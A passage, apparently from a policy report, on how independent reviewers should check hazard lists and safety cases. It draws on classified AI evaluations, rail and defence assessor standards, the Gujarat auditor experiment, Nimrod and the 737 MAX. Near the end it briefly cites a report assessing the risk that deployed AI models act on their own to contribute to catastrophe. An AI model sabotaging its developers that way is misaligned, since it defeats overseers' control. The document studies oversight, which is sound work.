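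The third choice is to have a government body answer set questions, such as whether the agent's hacking ability exceeds a threshold. The developer may get little more than a yes or no. Under the executive order, agencies share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", so a developer might never learn the reasons for the answer. The body also has no duty to look for other hazards. The order's benchmark covers cyber capabilities, for example, so a low score would be no evidence about biological weapons.

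In *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), the Federation of American Scientists objects that the NSA's director both sets the threshold and decides which models meet it, with no outside experts to catch errors. It proposes adding assessors from federally funded research centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which already have secure facilities and take no money from the developers they would assess. The agencies would still make the final decision. The assessors would be less independent of the government than of AI companies, because the Department of Defense already has contracts with the centres.

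The separate group is probably the best choice for identifying hazards, provided that one cleared member of the main team also belongs to it and can explain the product. Set questions are more useful for confirming hazards already on the list. The NNSA's work with Anthropic combined the two, with a long search followed by a check of particular labels.

### Fewer people to ask

Secrecy also reduces the number of people who can look for hazards. Suppose 60 people in the world understand both how developers train models and how a certain weapon works. Of these, 20 have the right citizenship, 10 of those 20 would agree to a background check, and 2 of those 10 are free. The company may have to accept whoever is available, regardless of how well they would do on a test with planted hazards.

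The people who hold clearances may also have learned about threats in the same few laboratories and agencies. A cleared group could then share a blind spot, like the five analysts in the earlier illustration, and no outsider would be able to notice it.

Publishing threat knowledge lets many more people search for hazards. In *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026), the senator points out that CAISI's public research on security flaws in the Chinese DeepSeek models helped companies avoid them, and argues that open findings help later researchers. Cryptographers have long relied on openness because they come to trust a code when it survives repeated attempts to break it.

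The argument against publication is that it also helps attackers. VandeHei reports that US intelligence officials feared China might steal AI companies' work on encryption, and that the administration asked the companies to pause that work. Constantin reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have done so. A pause makes theft less damaging, but it also stops the work of the people most likely to find the next weakness in time to fix it.

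A company can't settle that dispute, but it can keep the secret part of a study small. It can describe the agent's permissions, training and customers in an ordinary meeting with people of any nationality, and send the cleared group only the questions that depend on secrets.

### Restricted knowledge in biology

Much of the sensitive knowledge in biology is unclassified, and the laboratory, journal or company that holds it decides who may see it. In December 2011, a US advisory board recommended that two journals leave important details out of papers on bird flu. The authorities then struggled to find a way to give the missing details to the scientists who needed them. In March 2012, the board reviewed revised versions and recommended publication after all.

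AI evaluators must also decide how much to disclose about their tests. According to UK AISI's summary, the Canadian AI Safety Institute favours as much transparency as possible about an evaluation's purpose and method, but would withhold sensitive data on weapons and cyber attacks. One reason for withholding material is that it could be misused. Another is that developers might train a model on published questions, and a high score would then mean little.

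A company can show restricted but unclassified material to a foreign virologist under a confidentiality agreement, which it could not do with classified information. An outside biosecurity institute may be able to see the material on the same terms and check the team's conclusions. But there is no common clearance, so each holder has to decide whom to trust, and one laboratory may refuse a specialist whom another has accepted. The company should record these refusals, because the missing material could leave a gap in the hazard list even if the team includes an excellent biologist.

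### Accepting a claim without seeing the evidence

When a safety case relies on secret evidence, its readers have to accept a claim they can't examine. The more thorough the search was, the more a reassuring result should persuade them. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 30% chance that the agent has a serious hazard of the kind a cleared group looked for, and the group reports finding none.

| Chance that the group would have found and reported the hazard | Chance that the hazard exists after all |
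|---|---|
| 20% | 26% |
| 40% | 20% |
| 80% | 8% |

Secrecy can weaken the result because the reader usually can't tell which row of the table applies, and because the group may find a hazard it isn't allowed to report. If the group would find the hazard 80% of the time but could report only half of what it finds, the second row applies instead of the third. The government and the company should therefore agree beforehand on what the group will announce if it finds something it can't describe.

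On 2 December 2026, US agencies announced that AI companies had made discoveries that affect the security of some encryption. The agencies' joint statement denied an "immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, *Feds*, 2026), while the NSA separately called the discoveries a "significant threat" (The Korea Herald, *US agency says recent discoveries by AI firms pose 'significant threat'*, 2026). The two descriptions are compatible, since a threat can be serious without being immediate, but they leave very different impressions, and outsiders could not check which was closer to the truth.

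Three days later, Anthropic (2026) said in a joint statement with OpenAI that researchers at the two companies, while testing unreleased models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. The weaknesses do not affect the newer US standards designed to resist quantum computers. The companies restricted access to the findings and did not disclose their methods, exactly when they made the discoveries, which encryption is weak, or how hard an attack would be. VandeHei reports that the companies had not broken encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power, a more alarming claim than any in the joint statement.

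Readers still have some evidence. Two companies reached similar findings separately, and both are moving their own systems to the newer encryption by the first half of 2027 instead of taking several years as planned. The move is expensive, which suggests that they believe what they have announced. This kind of evidence is less useful for judging a claim that a product is safe, because a company that wants to sell the product would act the same way whether or not the claim was true.

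### Cleared assessors and classified annexes

Defence programmes have to make safety arguments that depend on secrets. They commonly keep as much of the safety case as possible in the main document and put the secret evidence in a classified annex. Suppose a ship's crew must shelter at a safe distance from a missile launcher, and the distance depends on classified data about the explosive. The main document would state that the shelter is far enough away and refer to the annex for the calculation. An assessor with the right clearance would read both and report whether the calculation supports the claim. Other readers could see which claim depends on the annex and who had accepted it.

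The assessor still needs the competence to judge the calculation, because a clearance shows only that a government trusts someone with secrets. It also helps if the assessor doesn't answer to the programme. The US Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which Congress created in 1988, oversees safety at nuclear weapons plants but is separate from the department responsible for them, the Department of Energy. The board's technical staff hold clearances. The board can't give the department orders, but it publishes its recommendations, except for any classified parts, and the Secretary of Energy has to respond.

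An AI company could do much the same with an annex for its cleared group's findings, a cleared assessor and a public statement. For the bug-fixing agent, the statement might read as follows (all details are invented).

> From 3 to 28 August 2026, four specialists at a government laboratory looked for ways that state-backed attackers could use or exploit our agent. They had access to classified information about such attackers. We gave them the version we planned to release and another without safeguards, but they did not see our training data. They found five hazards, two of which were already on our list. The safety case describes four of them and what we have done about each. The fifth, and our response to it, are in a classified annex. A cleared assessor, chosen and paid by the government, read the annex and accepted our response. The assessor also tested the specialists on a description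 with 20 planted hazards, of which they found 13. The specialists did not consider biological or chemical weapons, and their findings do not cover any tools or permissions that we add after 28 August.

The test with planted hazards shows roughly how thorough the search was, and the company can publish the score without revealing the hazards. Readers who object to relying on the fifth hazard at least know that it exists and who judged the response.

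The government would have to approve the statement, and might object to publishing even the number of hazards. If the company waits until the end to ask, it may be allowed to publish only the reassuring sentences, so it should agree on a template with the government before the work starts, with blanks for the numbers. If the government later refuses to release a number, the company should publish the statement with that blank left in.

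## Setting the degree of independence in rail and defence

The cleared assessor in the invented statement judged other people's search for hazards and took no part in it. Railways and defence ministries have long used assessors in this way, with rules on what they may do and how independent of the project they must be. The required independence generally increases with the harm the system could do. It is seldom total, because the people who understand a system best usually work for the company that builds or runs it.

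### What an assessor does with a hazard list

Under EU law, a company that makes a significant change to the railway, such as installing new signalling, has to assess the risks and appoint an assessment body to examine the result. The European Union Agency for Railways' *Recommendation for Use 01* sets out a method in which the assessor judges whether the company's search captured all reasonably foreseeable hazards. This is more demanding than checking that the company went through each step, which some assessors believed was all they had to do.

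The assessor reads the description of the system, the project's plans and the competences of the people who carried out the risk assessment. The assessor then decides which risks look worst, regardless of how the company ranked them. On a railway, these include any that could lead to a collision or derailment. The assessor does not have to show the company the assessment plan in detail, because the company might then put its effort into the areas to be examined.

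For the worst risks, the assessor takes a "vertical slice", following a risk through every stage of the company's work. In the earlier HAZOP example, the assessor might follow the row about corrosion from the drawing to the minutes, the risk estimate, the inspection schedule and the pipe. The assessor also checks that each hazard on the list has someone responsible for it. If the company has passed a hazard to another company, that company must have accepted it in writing.

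Assessors can examine a sample of the rest. Suppose the list has 200 hazards and the company has handled ten of them badly. An assessor who picks 20 at random has about a two in three chance of picking at least one of the ten. But sampling cannot find hazards that are missing from the list.

So the assessor also has to search without the project's list. Spalding, in *Independent Safety Assessment in the Railway Industry*, recommends structured brainstorming and looking at the system from a different angle than the project did. For the pipe that carries material A, the assessor could write down possible causes of a leak before opening the minutes. If the assessor has written down corrosion and the project's list lacks it, the assessor can find out why.

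An audit compares the written procedure with what people did, and might reveal that the study leader skipped a session. In an interview, an operator might mention that the team spent four minutes on a pipe because it was late on Friday. The agency wants assessors to report serious problems at once, by telephone if necessary, then confirm them in writing and track each one until the company solves it. Any remaining disagreement goes into the final report.

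The company can still overrule the assessor, but it has to document and justify its reasons (Jovicic, *Explanatory Note on the CSM Assessment Body in Regulation (EU) N°402/2013*). The assessor's influence therefore depends partly on whether the safety authority reads the report closely.

### Where assessment turns into design

The European Union Agency for Railways' *Recommendation for Use NR 03* bars assessors from redoing the company's work or advising it on how to analyse the system they are assessing. In Jovicic's examples, an assessor may describe good practice, explain what a standard means or set out the consequences of a technology choice, but may not recommend a particular design, technology or safeguard. In the HAZOP example, the assessor could say that the team has no evidence the pipe will resist material A, but could not tell the team which steel to buy, because the assessor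 would later have to judge that choice.

Assessing and contributing are harder to separate for hazard lists. An assessor who notices a missing hazard has to report it. But if the assessor reports 30 missing hazards and the company copies them all into its list, the assessor is now judging a list they partly wrote, and nobody independent has examined those entries.

It is more useful to report why the hazards are missing, for example because nobody at the sessions knew how pipes fail. The company can then repeat the search with the right people. The assessor should report anything dangerous immediately, but could hold back a few minor omissions to see whether the new list includes them. Much like a test with planted hazards, this would give some indication of whether the second search was better.

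### From an independent person to an independent organisation

IEC 61508, the standard for electronic safety systems, defines three grades of independence for functional safety assessors. An independent person takes no part in the work being assessed and has no direct responsibility for it. An independent department is separate from the departments that do the work. An independent organisation has management and other resources separate from those of the organisation that does the work.

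The standard has two scales for choosing a grade of independence. The first is based on the worst consequence and covers the early stages of a project, including hazard analysis. The second is based on the safety integrity level (SIL), which expresses how reliably the safety system must work, from 1 to 4, and covers the design of that system. Spalding reproduces a version of the SIL scale from British railway guidance. The two scales have the same steps, but a given consequence does not always lead to the SIL at the same step.

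| Worst consequence | SIL | Minimum independence |
|---|---|---|
| Minor injury | 1 | Person |
| One death, or serious permanent injury | 2 | Person or department |
| Several deaths | 3 | Department or organisation |
| Very many deaths | 4 | Organisation |

Where the table gives two grades of independence, the higher one is appropriate if the design is new or complex, or if the company has little experience with similar designs.

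The consequence scale is weak for assessing a hazard list, because the company normally takes the worst consequence from that same list. If the HAZOP team overlooked a reactor explosion, the worst entry might be a burn, and a close colleague would count as independent enough to assess the work. It is safer to set the degree of independence before the team starts, based on the worst accident that similar systems have had.

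Even at the highest grade, which calls for an independent organisation, a company may be able to use an internal body. Under a note in IEC 61508, that body must be skilled in assessment and have management and resources separate from the development team's.

### The European railway rules

EN 50126 is the European standard for managing reliability and safety on railways, and EN 50129 covers electronic signalling. *When is the Assessor independent?* (2008), a blog post, explains that under the 2003 edition of EN 50129 the assessor could not belong to the same organisation as the project manager, the designer or the people who check the design. However, a draft guide counted an autonomous in-house body as an organisation in its own right, provided the safety authority accepted its degree of independence.

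According to the post, authorities often accepted the assessment divisions of large suppliers as assessors. These divisions knew the products well, and the supplier's reputation depended on their integrity. Outside assessors were not entirely independent either, since the supplier paid them. The point about payment is good, but the argument from reputation is weaker, because a supplier that fears for its reputation may also want to keep a bad finding quiet. The post suggests in-house assessment for SIL 1 and 2 or simple projects, and outside assessment for SIL 3 and 4 or complex ones. This is one writer's reading, and EN 50129 has had a new edition since the post was written.

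Jovicic points out that the EN standards require an assessor to be competent and independent but do not require proof of either. EU law requires that proof through the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 402/2013* (2013), which established a common safety method for assessing risk. An assessment body must normally be accredited or officially recognised, which requires it to meet ISO/IEC 17020, the international standard for inspection bodies, and extra requirements for railway competence. The regulation applies to significant changes in operations and organisation as well as equipment.

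The company making the change decides whether it is significant, and the assessment body has no say in that decision. A company that calls a change not significant can avoid independent assessment, though it must document its reasons and the national safety authority may check them later. Unless the law names a particular body, the company also chooses its own assessor from those that qualify.

### Types A, B and C

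The 2012 edition of ISO/IEC 17020 sorts inspection bodies into three types by their independence. Jovicic confirms that all three can act as assessment bodies on the railways, as long as they have had no part in the design, operation or risk assessment of the change. He explains that some railway subjects have so few experts that a company may have to prefer competence to full independence.

| | Type A | Type B | Type C |
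|---|---|---|---|
| Where it sits | Outside any organisation that designs, makes, supplies, owns, uses or maintains the items it inspects | In a separate, identifiable part of such an organisation | In an identifiable part, which need not be separate |
| Whom it serves | Any client | Only its parent organisation | Its parent, other clients or both |
| Who may do design work | Neither the body nor its staff | Neither the body nor its staff, for the items it inspects | The body may, but the same person may not normally design and inspect one item |

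An inspection body must fully meet the main rules for Type A to qualify. If it does some design work on the items it inspects, an accreditor cannot excuse this on the grounds that the body has taken precautions, according to *Application of ISO/IEC 17020:2012 for the Accreditation of Inspection Bodies* (2020) by ILAC, the global association of accreditation bodies.

Type B is the closest of the three to a safety team inside an AI company. The International Accreditation Service's *Understanding ISO/IEC 17020:2012* (2021) quotes its three safeguards. The inspection body may serve only its parent organisation. Its staff's responsibilities must be clearly separated from those of other staff by its place in the organisation and its reporting lines. Neither the body nor its staff may design, make, supply, install, use or maintain the items they inspect, or do anything else that conflicts with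 their independent judgement. They may still explain their findings to the designers and exchange technical information with them.

All three types must also meet general rules on impartiality. BBSQ's *Conformity assessment* (2022), a Bahamian draft standard with the same text, requires a body to keep looking for threats to its impartiality, such as ownership, shared staff, contracts or finances, and to show how it removes or reduces them. The body may not pay inspectors in a way that influences their results. The International Accreditation Service warns about bonuses for finishing quickly, which would be particularly harmful in hazard identification because they would reward inspectors for overlooking hazards.

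The service also notes that an owner or board member could influence a result by choosing the inspectors for a job, affecting their pay, taking part in decisions or changing how they work. The same influences are worth checking for with an in-house assessor. An assessor whom the head of the project can replace halfway through has little independence, even if the organisation chart shows them as separate.

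Type C bodies face much weaker rules. They need only "adequate" separation of responsibilities, and regulations can allow one person to both design and inspect the same item. In 2022 European Accreditation confirmed that a type C body can be part of a company that designs similar items.

In March 2026 a new edition of the standard replaced the three types with two, type A and type non-A, as ISO's *Conformity assessment* (2026) explains. *ISO/IEC 17020:2026 Gap Analysis* (2026), from the Australian accreditor NATA, shows that type non-A has essentially the old type C rules. The new edition drops type B's special safeguards and makes type A slightly stricter by also barring its staff from working on competing products.

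A well-separated in-house body and a barely separated one can therefore now have the same label. The accreditor may still examine the difference, because NATA's *ISO/IEC 17020 Standard Application Document* (2026) allows it to look at the structure of the entire parent company. But anyone who reads "type non-A" in a safety case should ask whether the body would have met the old type B rules, and a company that meets them should describe how.

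### Defence in Britain and the United States

British defence relies heavily on contracts. The Ministry of Defence's *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems* (2023), Part 1 of the current Defence Standard 00-056, applies to the products, services and systems that a contract covers. Many projects have an independent safety auditor, whose job resembles that of a railway assessor. Under IET guidance for one such project, the auditor can examine the safety records of every party, including military users and the teams responsible for connected equipment. However, the auditor has a right of access to other companies only if the contract provides one. If the contract omits the maker of a crucial sensor, the auditor might be unable to check hazards that start with that sensor.

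Whoever hires the auditor can put pressure on them. A contractor that pays the auditor may also decide who gets the next audit. If the ministry's project team pays, the contractor has less influence, but the team may be anxious to get the equipment into service. The inquiry into the 2006 loss of an RAF Nimrod aircraft found that using an outside auditor does not guarantee a searching review.

The Ministry of Defence's *JSP 815 Annex H* (2026) sets out principles for auditing the ministry's own safety management. One is that auditors should be independent of the activity they audit where possible. The stated aim of the principles is for auditors working separately to reach similar conclusions in similar circumstances.

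The ministry also has its own regulator, the Defence Safety Authority. According to the Ministry of Defence, it regulates safety across defence and investigates accidents under a charter from the Secretary of State. Its staff work in the same ministry as the projects they regulate, but their authority comes from the Secretary of State, not the projects.

MIL-STD-882E, the 2012 edition of the US Department of Defense's system safety standard, has no general requirement for an independent assessor. The programme and its contractor identify the hazards, and the more serious a risk is, the more senior the official who has to accept it. A programme manager can accept a medium risk, but a high one goes to the top acquisition official of the service concerned. For the two most serious levels, a representative of the equipment's users must also agree. Separate boards review some weapons, including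 the US Navy's explosives.

This arrangement makes it hard for a programme manager to accept a grave danger quietly. It does much less to ensure that every risk is found, because a senior official can only consider risks that somebody has identified. The programme's own rating also determines who hears about a risk, so a manager short of time has a reason to rate it as medium.

### Choosing an assessor for automatic train doors

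An assessor's independence has at least four dimensions: management (who can give the assessor orders or change the report), money (who pays, and who decides whether the assessor gets more work), prior involvement (whether the assessor would be judging their own earlier work or advice), and technical viewpoint (whether the assessor learned the same methods and assumptions as the project team). The independence rules in ISO/IEC 17020 cover management, ownership, contracts and design work but not technical viewpoint, so a type A body could have all the same blind spots as the people it assesses.

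Suppose a train operator wants software to open the doors automatically at stations, using a new sensor that detects the platform. If the doors opened on the wrong side, several people could die. The operator has three candidates for assessor.

| | In-house unit | Rail consultancy | Lift consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Management | Has no boss in common with the project below the chief executive | Separate | Separate |
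| Money | Gets its whole budget from the operator | Gets 45% of its income from the operator | Would get 5% of its income from the operator |
| Prior involvement | None | Advised the project on which sensor to buy | None |
| Technical viewpoint | Uses the same hazard checklist as the project | Trained several of the project's engineers | Knows automatic doors but not these trains |

The rail consultancy is the worst choice, even though it looks independent on an organisation chart. It gave the kind of advice about the sensor that Jovicic rules out, and it depends on the operator for nearly half its income. Sending different staff would not solve this, because the firm would still be judging its own recommendation.

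On the IEC 61508 scale, the possibility of several deaths and the use of new technology favour an independent organisation, and therefore the lift consultancy. But the consultants may not know that drivers sometimes stop short of the platform in fog, or that depot staff tape over sensors during cleaning. The in-house unit probably knows both, but may be reluctant to delay a project that the chief executive has announced.

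Suppose the project has missed a serious hazard. The in-house unit has a 60% chance of noticing it and, if it does, a 60% chance of reporting it firmly, so the overall chance of a firm report is 36%. The lift consultancy has a 35% chance of noticing it and, if it does, a 95% chance of reporting it firmly, so its overall chance is 33%. On these figures, the lift consultancy's greater independence does not quite make up for its lack of knowledge.

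The operator can improve on both. If three weeks with drivers and depot staff raised the consultants' chance of noticing the hazard to 50%, their chance of both noticing and reporting it would be about 48%. If the in-house unit also wrote its own report without seeing theirs, the chance that at least one report included the hazard would be about 66%, provided the two reviews were independent. The operator could instead protect the in-house unit, for example by letting it report directly to the safety authority. If that raised the unit's chance of reporting the hazard once noticed to 90%, its chance of both noticing and reporting it would be 54%, even without the consultants.

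The operator should therefore appoint the lift consultancy to lead, give it those three weeks, and ask the in-house unit for a separate report. The consultants can ask the unit's engineers for facts about the trains, but should not show them draft findings until both reports are finished. The contract should set a fee that does not depend on what the consultants find, give them access to the sensor's maker, and require the operator to tell the safety authority if it ends the work early. Both reports should go to the authority in full, including any hazard that appears in only one of them.

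## Evidence that independence changes what reviewers report

In the train-door example, which used invented figures, the outside firm was less likely than the in-house unit to notice a hazard but more likely to report it firmly. The best real evidence comes from auditing, where researchers can sometimes compare a reviewer's report with the truth. It shows that independence has a large effect on what reviewers report, but there is much less evidence about how it affects what they notice.

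### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, factories in the Indian state of Gujarat that could pollute heavily have had to send the state regulator a yearly environmental audit. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor, who was supposed to visit three times a year and measure pollutants in the factory's air and water. Under the rules, the regulator recertified audit teams every two years, no firm could audit a factory for more than three years in a row, and an auditor could lose its certificate for a false report. But auditors and factories said a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees, while a proper audit of a textile factory cost about 40,000, so some auditors were probably not taking all the readings.

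Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year experiment with the regulator on 473 factories. They randomly chose about half for a new system with four parts:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to accept it.
- The auditor received a fixed fee from a central pool, set at 45,000 rupees in the first year.
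- Engineering colleges that could not compete for these audits repeated a random 20% of the readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how well an auditor's readings matched the colleges'. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end, the colleges also took readings at a sample of factories under the old system. The table compares the share of readings above the legal limit, calculated from the researchers' estimates.

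| | Colleges' readings | Auditors' readings |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | 44.3% | 15.5% |
| New system | 38.5% | 33.1% |

Under the old system, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system cut this to about 5% but did not end false reporting. For airborne particles, 73% of auditors' readings under the old system were between 75% and 100% of the limit, low enough to pass but not so low as to look suspicious. The share fell to 39% under the new system, but the colleges found only 14% of readings at those factories in that range.

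Factories in the new system also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. Most of the reduction came from water pollution and from the dirtiest factories, which faced the harshest penalties. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed. A few factories in the old system had extremely high readings, and limiting their influence lowers the estimated reduction to between 0.11 and 0.14.

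### Which changes deserve the credit

Some firms worked under both systems in the same year, and they reported 18 percentage points fewer readings as within the limit where the new system applied. These firms could evidently report violations but did so less often when the factory had hired them, so better auditors do not explain the result. The researchers also compared the same firms' readings with the colleges' and found an effect in the same direction, but it was less certain.

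It is much harder to say which part of the new system made the difference, because the researchers introduced the first three together and the sample was too small to test each separately. They also argue that the parts depend on one another. If factories still chose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would bring in business even with some repeat readings. Without repeat readings, an auditor could take both the higher fee and a bribe.

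Some separate evidence supports paying auditors by accuracy. When this pay began, reported pollution under the new system rose by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the old system. But every auditor in the new system switched to the new pay terms at once, so the estimate depends on assumptions about how pollution would otherwise have changed. There is also tentative evidence that auditors became more accurate at factories in the old system soon after the colleges checked one of their clients.

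The experiment is therefore good evidence for the combined measures, but it doesn't show that a reviewer will be candid merely because someone other than the developer pays the fee.

### Bias without intent

*Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006) argues that professionals often do not realise how far a conflict of interest has compromised them. This differs from fabrication, because an auditor who invents a reading knows that it is false. Later experiments support the paper's claim, although the best evidence did not come from professionals.

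In the first experiment in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010), 139 auditors from a large accounting firm judged five cases that the accounting rules did not clearly settle, though nine later withdrew their answers. Half the auditors read that the company whose accounts they were judging had hired them, and half that an outside investor had. The first group approved the company's accounts 29% of the time and the second 21%. The difference is modest, but the auditors had no real money at stake, and the consent form had told them that the study concerned auditor independence and bias. Since the cases had no clear right answer, the experiment can't show which group judged better.

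In the second experiment, 112 members of the public negotiated the sale of a fictional company in groups of four, with one agent advising the buyer and another the seller. Each agent also gave the researchers a private valuation and earned a bonus if it was within $3 million of an expert panel's figure of $14 million. Even in private, the sellers' agents valued the company at $17.6 million on average and the buyers' agents at $9.8 million. The buyers' agents thought their role had lowered their valuations by only about $0.1 million.

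Agents on a fixed fee were biased too, and the method of payment made no clear difference. In a third experiment, agents who never met their clients appeared less biased than the others, but the difference could have been due to chance.

If hazard reviewers behave similarly, someone working for a developer may sincerely conclude that a hazard is not credible. Protecting whistleblowers would not help, because the reviewer would have nothing to disclose. A fixed fee might not help either. The new system in Gujarat worked, but it also ended the factory's control over the auditor's appointment and told auditors that someone might repeat their measurements. A pollution reading is also much easier to correct than an opinion about what is credible.

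### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, an RAF Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after mid-air refuelling, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had reached a hot-air duct, most likely after overflowing during the refuelling. The inquiry's report, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), criticised three organisations for their work on the aircraft's safety case between 2001 and 2005. Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230* reproduces the review's executive summary, which describes what each organisation did.

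BAE Systems, the manufacturer, wrote the first two phases and left 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified". Hazard H73, a fire involving the hot-air duct, was both. At handover meetings in 2004, BAE gave its customer the impression that the work was complete and deliberately did not disclose how much remained.

The Ministry of Defence's project team had put a fairly junior person in charge of the task. The team did not read BAE's reports carefully, accepted the work and then classified the outstanding hazards itself, rating H73 "tolerable".

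QinetiQ, a separate company, was the independent adviser. It never clarified its role, sent someone poorly briefed to the crucial meeting, and then signed off BAE's work without reading any of the reports.

The duct fire was on the list, so a reviewer looking only for missing hazards could have passed over it. The search for hazards was also poor, and the inquiry concluded that careful work would have identified the fire risks from both the duct and the refuelling system.

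QinetiQ's formal independence failed mainly because QinetiQ did not do the review. A separate employer can protect a reviewer's judgement from pressure, but QinetiQ had not read enough to form a judgement. The people involved also widely assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years, and independent management does not remove an assumption that the reviewer shares.

Haddon-Cave (2017), the judge who led the inquiry, later also wrote in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* that nobody at the Nimrod's home base had helped to write the safety case, and very few people there knew it existed. He added that audits of military safety cases tended to examine process rather than substance. He recommended that the regulator and the armed services write safety cases "in-house", with a major role for the people who fly and maintain the aircraft.

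He also made independence one of four principles for the new system, but applied it to oversight, as Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* explains. In effect, he wanted people who knew the aircraft to look for its hazards, overseen by people who were free of operational pressure. An AI developer can't use his recommendation to justify writing its own safety case without outsiders, because he wanted to take that job away from the manufacturer, among others.

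### The Boeing 737 MAX

The reviewers at Boeing were company employees whom the FAA had authorised to do some of its certification work. Four of them knew how slowly a test pilot had reacted to MCAS. Two 737 MAX aircraft later crashed, killing 346 people.

*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) is the final report of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's investigation. The majority party's staff wrote it, so it is less neutral than an accident investigator's report. Production pressure comes first among its five themes, according to Security Management's *U.S. House Committee Releases Report on Boeing's 737 MAX*.

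The investigators documented several cases in which Boeing's authorised representatives had not given the FAA information that could have made the aircraft safer. Business Jet Traveler reports that in some cases in 2016 a representative raised concerns inside the company but did not pass them on to the FAA, and Boeing did not adequately change the design. A hazard can therefore go unfixed even when a reviewer notices it and raises it internally, if the only people who hear about it are under pressure to deliver the aircraft.

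The investigators also argued for a duty to disclose results like the test pilot's. A bill that the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure (2020) described that September would have required the FAA to approve new members of the company units that work on the FAA's behalf. It would also have penalised anyone in the company who interfered with them, and extended whistleblower protection to manufacturers' employees. These measures address appointments, pressure on staff and how concerns reach the regulator. They would do less about the engineers' faulty technical assumptions, which the committee also blamed for the crashes.

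Neither inquiry shows how much independence would have helped. Boeing's representatives had a conflict of interest, but the company also had no duty to disclose the test result, and a single case can't separate the effects of the two. Inquiries may also overrepresent cases where people knew about a hazard and failed to act, because a known hazard can leave a worksheet or an email for investigators to find, while one that nobody imagined can't.

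### From honest readings to hazard lists

The auditors in Gujarat knew which pollutants to measure and where, but a hazard reviewer has to think of dangers that nobody has listed. That takes imagination and knowledge of the system as well as candour. Whether an outsider's candour makes up for knowing less about the system depends on how candid the in-house reviewer already is.

Under the old system in Gujarat, auditors reported about 35% as many violations as the colleges measured. Under the new one, they reported 86% as many. If in-house and outside hazard reviewers differed by that much, an outsider could notice 59% fewer hazards than an in-house reviewer and still report as many. If in-house reviewers instead report 80% of what they notice and outsiders report 95%, an outsider could notice at most 16% fewer and still report as many. Most safety engineers are probably closer to the second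 case, since Gujarat's audit market was by all accounts unusually bad.

Independence might also help reviewers find more. Reviewers can search properly if the fee covers the work, but audits under Gujarat's old system were often priced too low to pay for all the readings. The private valuations suggest that working for one side also affects what people believe, so a reviewer paid by the developer might stop searching sooner. This is only an inference, because the agents were valuing a company from information they already had and didn't need to think of anything new.

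None of these experiments or inquiries compared how many hazards independent and dependent reviewers found in the same system. Researchers could do so using the planted hazards described earlier. They could give 60 reviewers a system description with 20 planted hazards, and tell half that the developer had hired them and half that a regulator had. Each reviewer would write a report for the client and then, without looking at the description again, give the researchers a private list of hazards, with a bonus for each planted hazard on it.

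Suppose the regulator's reviewers list an average of 12 planted hazards both in their reports and in private. If the developer's reviewers average 8 in their reports but 12 in private, working for the developer has made them less candid. If they average 8 in both, it has affected what they notice or take seriously, and encouraging them to speak up would not be enough.

### Who appoints, pays, reads and checks

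The first question about a reviewer is who appointed them and who can dismiss them. Factories in Gujarat could choose a lenient auditor, and Boeing employed the representatives who were certifying its aircraft. Rotating reviewers does little to help if the company chooses the replacement, as the three-year limit in Gujarat shows.

A reviewer's fee should not depend on the findings, and it should be large enough to cover a proper search. A reviewer who is free to report anything but has only two days to read 400 worksheet rows will probably miss many hazards.

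The report should go directly to someone who can act on it and does not need the project to finish on time. At Boeing, some concerns never reached such a person. Sending the report to a regulator is not enough by itself. Gujarat's regulator received all the false readings, but it considered the audits too unreliable to use for enforcement and mostly reviewed them as a formality.

Someone must therefore check the reviewer's work too. QinetiQ could sign off reports it had not read because nobody tested whether it had read them. For a hazard study, a second reviewer with no stake in the project or in the first reviewer's business could repeat the search on a fifth of the system's parts, chosen at random after the first report is complete. If the system has 20 parts and the first reviewer skipped five, checking four would give about a 72% chance of including at least one skipped part.

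## In-house teams and outside reviewers at AI companies

An in-house team at an AI company can do most of the work of listing hazards and, if the company protects the team, can help challenge the list. But its members work for people who want to release the model, so they lack the independence a safety case requires for judging whether the search for hazards was good enough. Outsiders have recently begun to review the safety arguments of Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Their reports give some idea of what independence from the developer adds and what reviewers can find only with the developer's help.

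### Who reviews safety inside the companies

Anthropic separates the staff who write its safety arguments from those who criticise them. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) argued that the company's deployed models posed a very low but not negligible risk of acting on their own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic published the report with an internal review by two members of staff, Daniel Ziegler and Evan Hubinger.

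Reviewers of this kind only advise. Under the 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether to release a model and inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The Trust elects a majority of the board, and its trustees may not directly hold company stock, as Fortune reported in October 2026. They therefore have a smaller financial stake than anyone else in the process. The Trust could have requested an outside review of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report but had not done so when Mowshowitz discussed the report in *Anthropic Risk Report*.

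Under OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework, a Safety Advisory Group of employees makes recommendations to the company's leaders, who decide. A board committee oversees them and has had the power to halt a release since the company's restructuring in October 2025. If a model reaches certain dangerous levels of capability, Google DeepMind's September 2025 Frontier Safety Framework bars the company from making it generally available until a corporate governance body, usually an internal council, judges its safety case adequate.

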